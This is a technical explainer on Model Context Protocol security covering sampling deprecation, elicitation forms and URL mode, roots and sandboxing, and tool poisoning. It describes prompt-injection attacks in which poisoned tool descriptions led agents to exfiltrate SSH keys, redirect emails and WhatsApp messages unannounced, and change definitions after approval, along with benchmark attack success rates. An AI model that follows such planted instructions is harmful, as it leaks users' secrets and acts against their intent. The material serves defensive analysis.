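The first is that few clients support it. Van Gent cites Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list. A similar list, Apify's *MCP Client Capabilities* (2025), marked 7 of 39 clients as supporting sampling as of its last update in February 2026. VS Code was among the seven, but ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor were not. The list is rough. For example, it shows Mistral's Le Chat as supporting sampling but not tools, which seems unlikely. It also counts products rather than users, and the Model Context Protocol project has no shared data on adoption, according to its deprecation policy.

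Low support also tends to sustain itself. Apify observes that developers build servers around the features they expect most clients to have, which gives client developers little reason to add the others.

The second reason is that sampling is hard to implement properly. According to Van Gent, a client needs human approval, logic for choosing a model, security measures and, since tools were added, support for repeated rounds of tool use. A developer can build a version without the approval step fairly quickly, but that version is the most exposed to attacks like Unit 42's.

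The third is that a server can call a model provider directly. The server's developer then chooses the model and its settings, and can receive the answer as the model writes it.

Van Gent considered removing the feature immediately but rejected this because some developers still use it. He also rejected making it an optional extension. Software has to behave as if an extension were absent unless both parties support it, and adding that logic to existing libraries would be complex and error-prone.

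Under the Model Context Protocol policy, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest revision that can drop sampling is therefore the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. Removal isn't automatic, and the maintainers may keep the feature longer or restore it through a new proposal. They can also shorten the period to as little as 90 days if a vulnerability can't be fixed while the feature remains and is either being exploited or covered by a published security advisory. Unit 42's demonstrations probably don't meet that test, because hosts can defend against them with review and limits.

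Even after removal, a client and server that both support an older revision can keep using sampling. Developers have to change some code before then, because the functions that servers used to request completions fail on connections that use the July 2026 revision. The official guides suggest different replacements. The Model Context Protocol guide to the TypeScript library tells developers to call a provider with their own API key. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, which covers the Python library, suggests putting the request in an `input_required` reply, which keeps the work on the client's model but still relies on the deprecated feature.

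### Whether removal improves security

Van Gent argues that deprecation has a "net positive" effect on security and introduces no new concerns. He considers sampling the most sensitive of the three features in the proposal, because servers could use it for prompt injection and to extract data through the client.

If sampling were removed, a malicious server could no longer spend the user's tokens on its own prompts or request context from other servers, and hosts would have less code to get wrong. But prompt injection through ordinary tool results would remain as easy as before.

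The harm falls mainly on people who use honest servers. If `digest_notes` calls a provider itself, the notes go to a company that the server's developer chose. The user can't read or edit the prompt, pick the model or refuse the request, and the host can't inspect any tool calls made along the way. The client has more control under sampling, though not the "complete control of user permissions and security measures" that the Model Context Protocol documentation describes, because the server already has the notes and could always have sent them elsewhere. But sampling did let an honest developer avoid involving a second provider. An organisation that has approved one provider for its documents may now have to assess another for each server it installs.

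With sampling, the host holds the API key and the server never receives it. Under the recommended replacement, the operator of a remote server can use its own key, but the developer of a local server will often have to ask the user for one. If that local server is malicious, it can use the key without sending any request that the host could count or refuse. For local servers, the replacement can thus bring back the token theft that removing sampling was supposed to prevent, and the user has to rely on whatever spending limit the provider offers.

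A local server that calls a model provider directly also needs internet access, so any sandbox it runs in must allow connections at least to the provider's address. With sampling, the host contacts the model, so the user could run the server in a sandbox with no network connection. This would prevent the server from sending files out directly, though it could still pass their contents to the host.

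How much users lose depends on how carefully their hosts supervised sampling. Most of the clients on Apify's list never offered sampling, so servers that needed a model when working with those clients already had to find one elsewhere. Van Gent's claim seems right for hosts that ran sampling requests without showing them to users. It is doubtful for hosts that showed users the prompts and limited their number, because those hosts would give up a working control. The claim that there are no new concerns also doesn't account for the keys and the network access.

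If `digest_notes` instead returns the notes unchanged for the host's model to summarize, it needs no key or second provider. But any hostile instructions in the notes then reach a model that may have access to the user's email. In a sampling run without tools, the model could not act on those instructions directly, though they might still affect the summary returned to the conversation.

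## Elicitation, or server requests for the user's input

**Elicitation** lets a server ask the user questions, rather than the host's model as in sampling. The maintainers have kept this feature. Servers need it because they often find out what is missing only after starting work, like the bug tracker in the earlier example. *Why MCP Needs Elicitation* (2026), an essay on the design, points out that without it, a server could return an error, but the model would then have to guess what to ask.

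Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, added in June 2025, the user's answers pass through the client. In URL mode, added in November 2025, the user goes to a web page, so passwords and keys don't pass through the client or the model. In the July 2026 revision, both modes use the `input_required` replies described earlier.

### Forms

The client draws the form from a schema that the server supplies. If the notes server wants to know where to save a digest, it might send this:

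```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Where should I save the digest?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "folder": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["Team", "Private"],
          "default": "Private"
        },
        "title": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 60 }
      },
      "required": ["folder"]
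    }
  }
}
```

The schema is flat, so a form can't contain other forms. Each field takes text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice of one or more items from a list. A text field can have length limits and one of four formats: email address, web address, date, or date and time. The Model Context Protocol page on elicitation says the maintainers left out richer structures to keep the client simple to use.

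The flat schema also helps security a little. The server can't supply its own layout or scripts, so the client controls what the form looks like and can check that dates are valid before sending anything. But the server writes each field's label and description in ordinary language, and these tell the user what to enter. Although the schema has no password type, a server can ask for a password in a plain text field, and the client's checks will pass because a password is valid text.

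Servers can also suggest answers, and clients that support this should fill them in for the user. A user who clicks "Submit" without reading the form then agrees to whatever the server chose, including any pre-ticked boxes. The specification doesn't limit the number of fields, but clients can set their own limit. The agent program OpenClaw, for example, accepts at most 12.

### Web pages

Suppose the notes server also needs to list the week's meetings, and the user keeps a calendar with another company. The server can use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without revealing the password.

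1. The server replies to the client's call with a link and a reason, such as "Connect your calendar to include meetings."
2. The client shows the user the full address and asks whether to open it.
3. If the user agrees, the client opens the page in a browser and repeats the call with the response `accept`.
4. The page, which belongs to the notes server, checks who the user is and sends them on to the calendar company. The user logs in there and approves the access.
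5. The calendar company issues a token to the notes server, which stores it under that user's identity.
6. The server finishes the call. If the user is still logging in when the repeated call arrives, the server can wait or return `input_required` again.

Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed URL mode in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*. They worried that without it, servers would invent their own workarounds or ask for API keys in forms. They also considered letting the client handle the login and pass the resulting token to the server, but MCP forbids this kind of token passthrough. If clients had handled payments, every client would have had to meet the card industry's security standard.

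URL mode keeps a secret from the client, the model, and any logs of theirs, but not from the server. In one of the specification's examples, the user types an API key into a page on the server's own site, and the server stores it. With OAuth, the server at least receives a token with limited access instead of the password.

### Accept, decline and cancel

The client returns one of three responses:

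| Response | What the user did | What the server might do next |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Submitted the form, or agreed to open the link | Use the answers, or check whether the user has finished on the web page |
| `decline` | Refused explicitly | Offer an alternative |
| `cancel` | Closed the dialog without choosing | Ask again later |

In URL mode, `accept` contains no data and means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may still close it, fail to log in or refuse access, so a host that displays "Calendar connected" on `accept` may be wrong. The November 2025 revision let the server notify the client when the user had finished. The July 2026 revision removed that notification, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, so the client learns the outcome by repeating the call. Clients should therefore give users a way to retry or abandon the call.

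### Which rules hold against a dishonest party

The specification assigns duties to both parties. The duties below are all absolute requirements except the one about links in forms, which is a SHOULD NOT.

| Rule | Party bound | What the other party can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask for passwords, keys, tokens or payment details in a form | Server | Catch obvious cases |
| Use only the modes the client has declared | Server | Refuse the request |
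| Keep clickable links out of forms | Server | Display them as plain text |
| Keep personal data and ready-made logins out of the link | Server | Very little, since the client often can't interpret the link |
| Check that the person who opens the link is the one who made the request | Server | Nothing |
| Show which server is asking, and offer decline and cancel | Client | Nothing, since the server can't see the screen |
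| Let the user review and change answers before sending them | Client | Nothing |
| Show the full address, and don't fetch or open it without consent | Client | Nothing |
| Open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it | Client | Nothing |

An honest client can follow its own rules whatever the server does, and most of those rules protect the user from a bad server. For example, the client knows which connection a request came from, so a server can't pose as another server if the host displays the name the user installed it under rather than one the server chose.

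The rules on links work in a similar way. Barbettini and Dawson point out that since servers should put links only in the `url` field, a client can refuse to make any other link clickable. Their proposal also warns of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to fetch an address the attacker can't reach, such as a page on a company's internal network. A client that doesn't fetch links in advance avoids that risk.

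Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) reports that many clients didn't check the sign-in address that a malicious server gave them when they connected, which let the researchers run code on users' computers through tools including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes the same weakness. Neither case involved elicitation, but a client that supports URL mode also has to open addresses chosen by servers. The client should check each address before asking for consent, because a user can't be expected to spot a malformed one. Refusing anything but HTTPS would be a simple start. Barbettini and Dawson wanted to require HTTPS, but the current specification only recommends it to servers, with an exception for development.

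Even a well-formed address can lead to a fake login page. Clients should highlight the domain and warn about suspicious characters, but the user still has to check that the domain is the right one. The host can't inspect what the user types on the page, because URL mode is designed to prevent this.

The ban on secrets in forms is much harder to enforce. A client could search the labels for words like "password", but a server can use different wording, and a strict filter would block some legitimate questions. The ban still keeps honest developers from sending keys through clients that might log them. It also lets a host warn users, beside every form, that no legitimate server will request a password there.

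The ban on requesting sensitive information has narrowed since elicitation was introduced. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's elicitation page forbade requests for "sensitive information" in general. The current page applies the term only to secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, so a server may ask for a name or an email address, and the user decides whether to answer. The page also now requires, rather than recommends, showing the user which server is asking.

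Honest servers also have to protect their users from one another. In the specification's example, Alice asks a server to connect to another company's service and receives a link. She tricks Bob, who uses the same server, into opening it. Bob logs in, thinking that he is connecting his own account, and the server stores access to his account under Alice's identity. The server can prevent this without help from Alice's client by having the link open one of the server's own pages first. That page continues to the other service only if the user logged in to the browser is the one whose call produced the link.

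### A server's confirmation and the host's permission

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with tools for creating projects and running queries. Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, says in the protocol's release announcement that these tools will be able to get the user's confirmation before they act, for example on the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The server doesn't keep sessions, which had made elicitation difficult under the older revisions.

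As of July 2026, the server required a call to the `confirm_cost` tool, which "confirms the user's understanding" of the cost, before it created a project. But the model makes that call, and the server can't tell whether the model asked anyone first. A form would be an improvement. If the model misunderstood a request or followed an instruction hidden in a web page, the server would still hold the query back until the client returned `accept`, which an honest client would do only after a person had agreed. django-stateless-mcp, a library for building servers, recommends this kind of confirmation for deletions and treats any response other than an explicit `accept` as a no. Its guide calls the elicitation "the enforcement" and describes tool annotations as only hints.

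That description is right only if the server is honest. The server writes the question, receives the answer and controls what happens next. An attacker who has taken over a database server like this one can make it ask about one project and delete another, ignore a refusal, or delete the data on the first call without asking.

The host's permission prompt comes earlier, before the client sends the call. It can show the actual arguments instead of the server's description of them, and if the user refuses, the server doesn't receive the call. *Why MCP Needs Elicitation* makes the same distinction, explaining that approving a server's form satisfies only the server's own process and that the host can still block the tool under its own rules. The essay also warns against giving both dialogs a generic "Allow" button. Being asked twice about one deletion is annoying, so a host's developers may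 be tempted to drop its prompt when they know that a server asks. With an untrusted server, that would remove the only prompt the server can't ignore.

The host's prompt doesn't protect data that a hijacked server can reach without waiting for a call. Only narrower access can protect that data, and whoever grants the access has to impose the limit. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a database user that can't write, and switches off the tools that make changes. This stops a confused model from making changes, whatever the user clicks, but Supabase's own server applies the setting, so it doesn't protect against a hijack of that server.

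### Evidence of deceptive requests

Little has been published on how attackers use elicitation, and Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* appears to give the only public demonstration. It concerns the November 2025 revision and a server that doesn't check logins. An attacker who had obtained a user's session identifier started a task in that user's session. The task needed credentials, so the server sent the user a form asking for them. The user saw a request from a server they trusted, and the attacker then collected the answers.

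Belt wrote both the test server and the client, and replaced the user with a setting that approved every request. The test therefore shows that the messages can take this route, but not whether a person would fill in the form. Anthropic passed the finding on to MCP's maintainers but closed the report as informative, because the server broke existing rules, including the ban on asking for credentials in a form. The July 2026 revision has no sessions to steal, and a server returns its question to whoever made the call, so the form would normally go to the attacker. Servers that still accept the older revision without requiring a login remain exposed.

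*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes a compromised server that asks for approval so often that the user stops reading, and then asks to delete all their documents. The scenario is untested, though it seems plausible. The catalogue recommends that clients limit how often servers can ask. The June 2025 specification also recommended a rate limit, but the current page on elicitation doesn't.

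### Client support

Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from a web-hosting company, compares ten clients and development kits as of August 2026:

| Client | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, OpenAI Codex, Cloudflare Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Documented, but users have reported a failure |
| Cursor, GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Not documented |
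| Goose, Vercel AI SDK | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI, Claude.ai | No | No |

Some clients let developers or users turn elicitation off. According to Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026), an agent built with its kit declares only the modes for which the developer has written a handler. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting that makes Codex reject all elicitation requests automatically. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has adopted both modes from MCP, along with the client's main duties.

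Uneven support for URL mode weakens the rule on secrets. A server that needs an API key from someone using Goose can't use the protocol to send them to a web page. Its developer can ask users to put the key in the server's settings before they start, which is less convenient, or ask for it in a form, which works but breaks the rule.

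## Roots, sandboxes and the files a server can reach

The host often knows which directories or files the user is working in, so a server doesn't always have to ask the user. The client can pass these locations to the server as **roots**. In Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, a guide to the Python library, an example bookshop server asks for the roots to decide where to save its catalogue. Roots are deprecated along with sampling, but they still work.

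### A list of directories

Suppose Ana has a coding assistant open on a project in `/home/ana/projects/garden`, and has installed a local server that reads and writes files. Under the July 2026 revision, the server can ask for the roots by putting a `roots/list` request in an `input_required` reply. The client then repeats the call with this answer attached:

```json
{
  "roots": [
    {
      "name": "Garden app",
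      "uri": "file:///home/ana/projects/garden"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each root must have a `file://` address and can have a name as a label. The list can include several roots, such as one for a website's visible pages and one for the code behind them. Under the November 2025 revision, the server could request the list directly, and a client that had declared `listChanged` had to notify the server whenever the list changed.

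The maintainers have changed how they describe roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), which covers the November 2025 revision, says that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem". The current Model Context Protocol page calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol doesn't make servers stay within them. In both revisions, servers SHOULD respect the roots and check paths against them. A guide to client features from Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that this isn't a MUST because "servers run code the client cannot control". It recommends roots for preventing accidents with servers the user already trusts.

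The absolute requirements on the page all apply to the client, which must check the addresses it lists and "implement proper access controls", but the client doesn't open the files. The page also suggests that hosts let users pick the folders "the server should have access to". A user who ticks one folder in such a picker could easily, and wrongly, conclude that a local server can't read the others.

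### A private key outside the project

Ana also has a private key file in `/home/ana/.ssh` that she uses to log in to other computers. The file is outside the root, but the local server runs with Ana's access rights, so it can read the file unless something prevents it.

The key could leak if prompt injection leads the model to request it from a benign server, or if the server itself is malicious. Three kinds of boundary might prevent this.

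When the list of roots is the only safeguard, enforcement depends on the server's developer. If the developer wrote no code to compare paths with the list, even an honest server opens whatever path it receives. A malicious server can read the key as soon as it starts, before the client sends any message.

A path check is code in the server that refuses requests for paths outside a set of allowed directories. If the check is correct, it protects the key from a misled model, but not from a malicious server, whose author can leave the check out.

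An operating-system sandbox works outside the server's code. A program normally has to send the operating system a request to open each file. The sandbox attaches extra rules to the server's process and any process it starts, and the operating system applies them to every request. The server can't lift these rules unless the sandbox has a flaw.

| Boundary | A misled model asks an honest server for the key | A malicious server tries to read the key |
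|---|---|---|
| List of roots | Depends on the server's code | Succeeds |
| Path check in the server | Fails, if the check is correct | Succeeds |
| Sandbox that denies access to `.ssh` | Fails | Fails |

The last row assumes someone has configured the sandbox to deny access to `.ssh`. This setting is easy to overlook because many sandboxes restrict writing much more tightly than reading.

### Two flaws in the reference filesystem server

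The MCP project publishes a filesystem server as a reference for other developers. The server checks paths against a list of allowed directories, which users supply when they start it. It can also take the list from the client's roots, according to the documentation reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*. The roots then restrict what the model can reach, but only because this server's developers chose to enforce them.

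Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, reported two flaws in the check in 2025. Beber works for the security company Cymulate.

- **Matching prefixes (CVE-2025-53110).** The server tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed directory. A neighbouring directory with a longer name could therefore pass. If `garden` was allowed, so was `garden-private`.
- **Symbolic links (CVE-2025-53109).** A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. The server did look up where a link led, and noticed when the target was outside the allowed directories. But the code handled that failure in the same way as a file that didn't exist yet, by checking the directory that contained the link. That directory was allowed, so the server followed the link.

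The prefix flaw would not have exposed Ana's key, because the path to `.ssh` doesn't begin with the path to her project. The link flaw could have exposed it if an attacker had placed a link where the server would accept it. In Beber's demonstration, someone with a less privileged account on the same Mac created the link, and Claude, running for a more privileged user, read a protected system file through it. Beber also used the flaw to write a file that macOS runs at login, so the flaw could be used to run programs as well as access files.

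During the tests, the server gave Claude access to a directory that wasn't on the allowed list. Claude then noticed this and commented that it might be a security vulnerability.

Both flaws score 7.3 out of 10 for severity. Beber reported them on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, advise users to upgrade to version 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. A correct check has to compare whole directory names rather than characters, and refuse access when a link leads outside the allowed directories.

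The server's developers meant to restrict it to certain directories but made two mistakes in a few lines of code. The operating system allowed the resulting reads and writes because the server had permission to make them. A sandbox limited to the same directories would have blocked them regardless of the server's code.

### The specification's advice on local servers

A local server poses a risk before it exchanges any MCP messages. The client launches the server by running a command from a configuration file, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker may have written that command.

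The strictest rules apply to clients that offer one-click installation. Before running a command, these clients must show it exactly and in full, make clear that it will run code on the user's system, and get explicit approval. These rules help against a command that is itself harmful, but they help less when the command downloads a package, since the user sees the package's name but not what its code does. They also don't cover someone who copies a configuration into a file by hand.

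The guidance lists sandboxing as a SHOULD, so it is recommended but not required. Clients are advised to start servers with minimal access to files and the network, and to let users grant more when a server needs it. The guidance also recommends warning users that servers run with the same privileges as the client.

The guidance recommends that local servers use stdio, so that only the client can reach them. For local servers that use HTTP, it recommends an access token or a restricted channel, since other processes on the machine could otherwise call them.

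### Whether a host's sandbox covers its servers

Several coding assistants now include a sandbox, but developers have designed these mainly to restrict the shell commands that a model writes. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that local MCP servers run outside the built-in sandbox, with the user's full access. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox, but follow permission rules instead.

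Users who want to confine the servers too can run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains. VS Code has a sandbox for individual servers, described in its *MCP configuration reference*, and a broader one for agents, described in its *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

| Sandbox | What it restricts | Local MCP servers |
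|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Outside |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime, around all of Claude Code | The whole program | Inside |
| VS Code's sandbox for one server | A single stdio server | Inside, if the user turns it on for that server |
| VS Code's agent sandboxing | Shell commands and the processes they start | Inside only when configured |
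| Docker Sandboxes | An agent in a small virtual machine | Outside, if they use stdio |

Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that local stdio servers run on the host computer, where they can access its files. A user could put an agent in a virtual machine, which is among the strongest forms of isolation, and still give a malicious server access to the files outside it.

GitHub's sandbox for its Copilot assistant also began with shell commands. GitHub (2026) describes the June preview as a foundation for wider isolation of its command-line program.

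A server inside a sandbox may still be able to read sensitive files. By default, a command in Claude Code's built-in sandbox can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, but can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so Ana would have to block access to her key herself. VS Code's settings for a single server likewise list the files it may not read, rather than those it may. OpenAI's coding agent Codex limits writes to the open workspace by default, and users can make chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable.

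If the key is readable, network limits provide a second layer of protection. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file isolation, because without the first a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without the second it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved internet domains, while VS Code's agent sandbox leaves outbound connections open unless the user restricts them. Neither sandbox's network limits stop a server from returning the key in a tool result, which the host would then normally send to the model's provider.

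When the host and its servers run in one sandbox, every server gets the access that the host needs. Claude Code has to reach Anthropic's computers and write to its own configuration directory. Some files in that directory determine which servers it starts, so Anthropic warns that a session able to change them could add a server that runs unsandboxed at the next launch. Users can block writes to those files, and can also use the sandbox runtime to wrap a single server with its own narrower rules.

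The host's settings also determine whether commands run in the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless another setting forbids this. Claude can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and depending on the permission settings, it may not need the user's approval to do so. Users can disable these retries. By default, GitHub Copilot is stricter. Its shell fails if the computer can't enforce the requested policy.

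### What replaces roots

Van Gent gives low adoption as one reason for deprecating roots, and the fact that servers don't have to respect them as another. The proposal lists several other ways to tell a server where to work:

- **Tool parameters.** The call names the directory or file. The host can inspect it before sending the call, but the model usually writes it.
- **Resource addresses.** The client asks for a particular item by its address, and the server finds the item.
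- **Server configuration.** The user or the host supplies the directory when the server starts, through a command-line argument or an environment variable.

None of these limits which files a server can reach by itself, because a malicious local server can ignore them all and a non-malicious one still has to check paths correctly.

The host supplies the roots, so a misled model can't add a directory to the list. If a developer replaces the list with a tool parameter and allows any directory it names, the model can choose both the file and the directory that is supposed to limit its access. The server's configuration should therefore set the allowed directory, and tool parameters should only select paths within it.

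Van Gent also argues that removing roots improves security, because servers will no longer learn details of the client's file system that could help them reach files outside the intended directories. The gain seems small, since a malicious local server can usually list the user's directories itself, and the replacements often give it the same paths. A remote server can't open files on Ana's disk even with roots, but without them it would no longer receive root addresses containing her username and project name.

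In VS Code, Ana could configure a server and its sandbox together. The server's name and command here are invented:

```json
{
  "servers": {
    "gardenFiles": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "garden-files",
      "args": ["${workspaceFolder}"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["${workspaceFolder}"],
          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh"]
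        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

VS Code replaces `${workspaceFolder}` with the path of the open project. The `args` line passes that path to the server, which may or may not stay within it. The `sandbox` block sets limits that the operating system enforces, so even a malicious server can't read the key. The server can still read other private files that Ana hasn't listed, and it can damage the project itself, since it needs write access there. VS Code also approves a sandboxed server's tool calls automatically, so Ana wouldn't see a prompt before the damage happened.

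This protection works only on macOS and Linux, and only in VS Code's own configuration format. The portable formats that VS Code also accepts have no setting for sandboxing a single server, so if Ana moves the server's entry to a file in one of those formats, she has to confine the server some other way.

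## Tool definitions and tool poisoning

A sandbox limits what a server's code can do, but not what the server sends to the host. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions to the model in a tool definition. This requires only text, so a server can do it from inside a well-configured sandbox.

### From the server's list to the model

Under the July 2026 revision, the notes server might answer a `tools/list` request with this definition of a search tool:

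```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "title": "Search meeting notes",
  "description": "Find notes that contain a phrase. Search before reading.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "phrase": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["phrase"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The `title` is for display, and each argument in the `inputSchema` can have its own description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows icons and a schema for the tool's output.

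The host converts the definitions from all its servers to the format its model provider expects and puts them in the model's context. The model processes all of them each time it runs, even if most of the tools are irrelevant to the user's request.

The specification calls the description "human-readable", but many hosts show users only a shortened version. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the field has no length limit or content restrictions. They also inspected the code of 12 agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build hosts, and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them.

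The model reads every tool definition before it calls anything, so a poisoned description can affect it even if it never uses that tool. The host can't have the model ignore all instructions in descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. For example, a model that ignored "Search before reading" would use the notes server badly. Malicious instructions take the same form and appear in the same field.

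### Annotations are unverified hints

The `annotations` field describes a tool's behaviour, mainly for the host's benefit. In a post from March, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four behavioural hints and what a client might do with them:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the permission prompt |
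| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeated call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files when the client calls it. The client sees the label and the result, but not what the server's code does. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations, such as the read-only label, as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

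That rule applies to the party that needs protection, but the specification doesn't define a trusted server. The post reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed, which would include a malicious one.

During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

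A false hint is dangerous mainly when it makes the client less careful. A client can accept `destructiveHint: true` from any server, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary warning. But if it accepts `readOnlyHint: true` from an unknown server, it may skip the confirmation prompt that would have stopped a deletion. The defaults are cautious for this reason, although the post says clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

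The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. If a safety measure depends on an annotation being true, the maintainers want something else to enforce it, such as the authorization layer or a sandbox. Supabase's read-only mode is an example, since the database itself blocks writes.

### Invariant Labs' two experiments

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The security company tested two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

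In the first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a text argument, and the tool's description contained instructions to fill this argument with the contents of private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private SSH key and a configuration file that can hold credentials for other servers, then sent both to the server as part of the call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the whole argument.

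The agent opened the files with its own access, so a sandbox around the server would not have protected them. The VS Code configuration in the previous section stops Ana's server from reading her key, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading the key and sending it to the server. She would have to restrict the agent's file access as well.

The second experiment demonstrated **shadowing**, in which one server's definition changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send emails and to a malicious one that offered another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained false instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead. It didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the call's arguments.

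Shadowing gets around the principle that servers shouldn't see into one another. The host had put both servers' definitions in the same context, and the model applied the malicious server's text to the email server's tool, even though the malicious server never saw the email server or the message. The email server received a well-formed call from a legitimate client, so it had no reason to refuse. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that models trust any source of convincing text, which makes them extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks.

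A host could reduce this risk by giving the model only the definitions it needs for the current task, or by keeping untrusted servers out of conversations that involve email. Either measure works against a malicious server because the host controls what enters the context, but both measures lose some of the convenience of connecting many servers at once.

### A definition that changes after approval

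A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull, in which a server changes a definition that the user has already approved. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The user connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that offers a "fact of the day". The second server's definition is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the second server starts, it publishes a new description of the same tool, with false instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The client doesn't tell the user about the change.
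3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent addresses it to the attacker's number and adds the user's chat history, which is already in the context.
4. The client asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, but the chat history is outside the visible part of the message field.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so a log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the agent sent the message from the user's own account.

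A poisoned definition can also have no noticeable effect at first and cause harm later, even if the definition never changes. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the conversation to the attacker only when the user types a common phrase. A user who tries out a new server for a few minutes might therefore see nothing wrong.

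These demonstrations used clients and models from early 2025. They show that the attacks could work, but not how often.

### How often models follow poisoned definitions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 45 real servers with 353 tools. The researchers wrote its 1,348 cases with the help of language models. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose, so the test measures whether models comply, not whether the calls cause harm.

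Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text.

Attacks that altered an argument in a tool call the user already wanted, such as the email and WhatsApp attacks, succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. Attacks that required an unrelated call succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on how the user's request triggered them.

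Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is that turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised the attack success rate at all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. For the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence on model size is weaker because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 27.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model, 58.5% for the 32-billion one and 50.6% for the 235-billion one.

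All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 mostly newer models in November 2026's most extensive comparison of frameworks, running each model through 12 frameworks and 45 attack scenarios. They also executed the tools and set up a server to receive any stolen data. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

- **Claude Fable 5**: 0.4%, the lowest rate.
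- **Claude Opus 4.8**: 1.5%, with 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description.
- **Amazon Nova Pro**: 49.7%, the highest rate.

The 22.9% includes attacks with different degrees of harm. In about two-thirds of the successful attacks, the evidence of success was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. Secret data reached the test server in 12.1% of the successful attacks, or just under 3% of all tests. The figure also covers attacks other than poisoned descriptions, which account for 26 of the 45 scenarios. Some of the others use channels such as tool results.

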